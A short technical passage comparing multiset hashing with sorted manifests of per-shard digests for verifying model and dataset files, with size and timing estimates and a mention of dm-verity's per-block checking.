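For 30 shards, the extra arithmetic of a multiset hash would take less than a tenth of a second, but the hash would save almost nothing, because the 30 digests in a manifest take up only 1,440 bytes and sorting them is practically instant. The loader must wait for the last shard with either method. A manifest also shows which file changed, and it needs only an ordinary hash function, which makes the code easier to review. A sorted manifest is the better choice for a few dozen known files, and even for 400.

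A multiset hash saves significant space only when there are far more items. A list of SHA-256 digests for BookCorpus's 74 million records would take up about 2.4 gigabytes, while the hash's running value takes up 256 bytes.

Dividing a model into millions of small blocks wouldn't make multiset hashing more useful. At 2.5 milliseconds per block, one worker would need almost 24 hours to hash the 34 million blocks of a 140-gigabyte model. A bad block would also go undetected until the last block had loaded. dm-verity avoids both problems because it uses ordinary hashes and checks each block separately.
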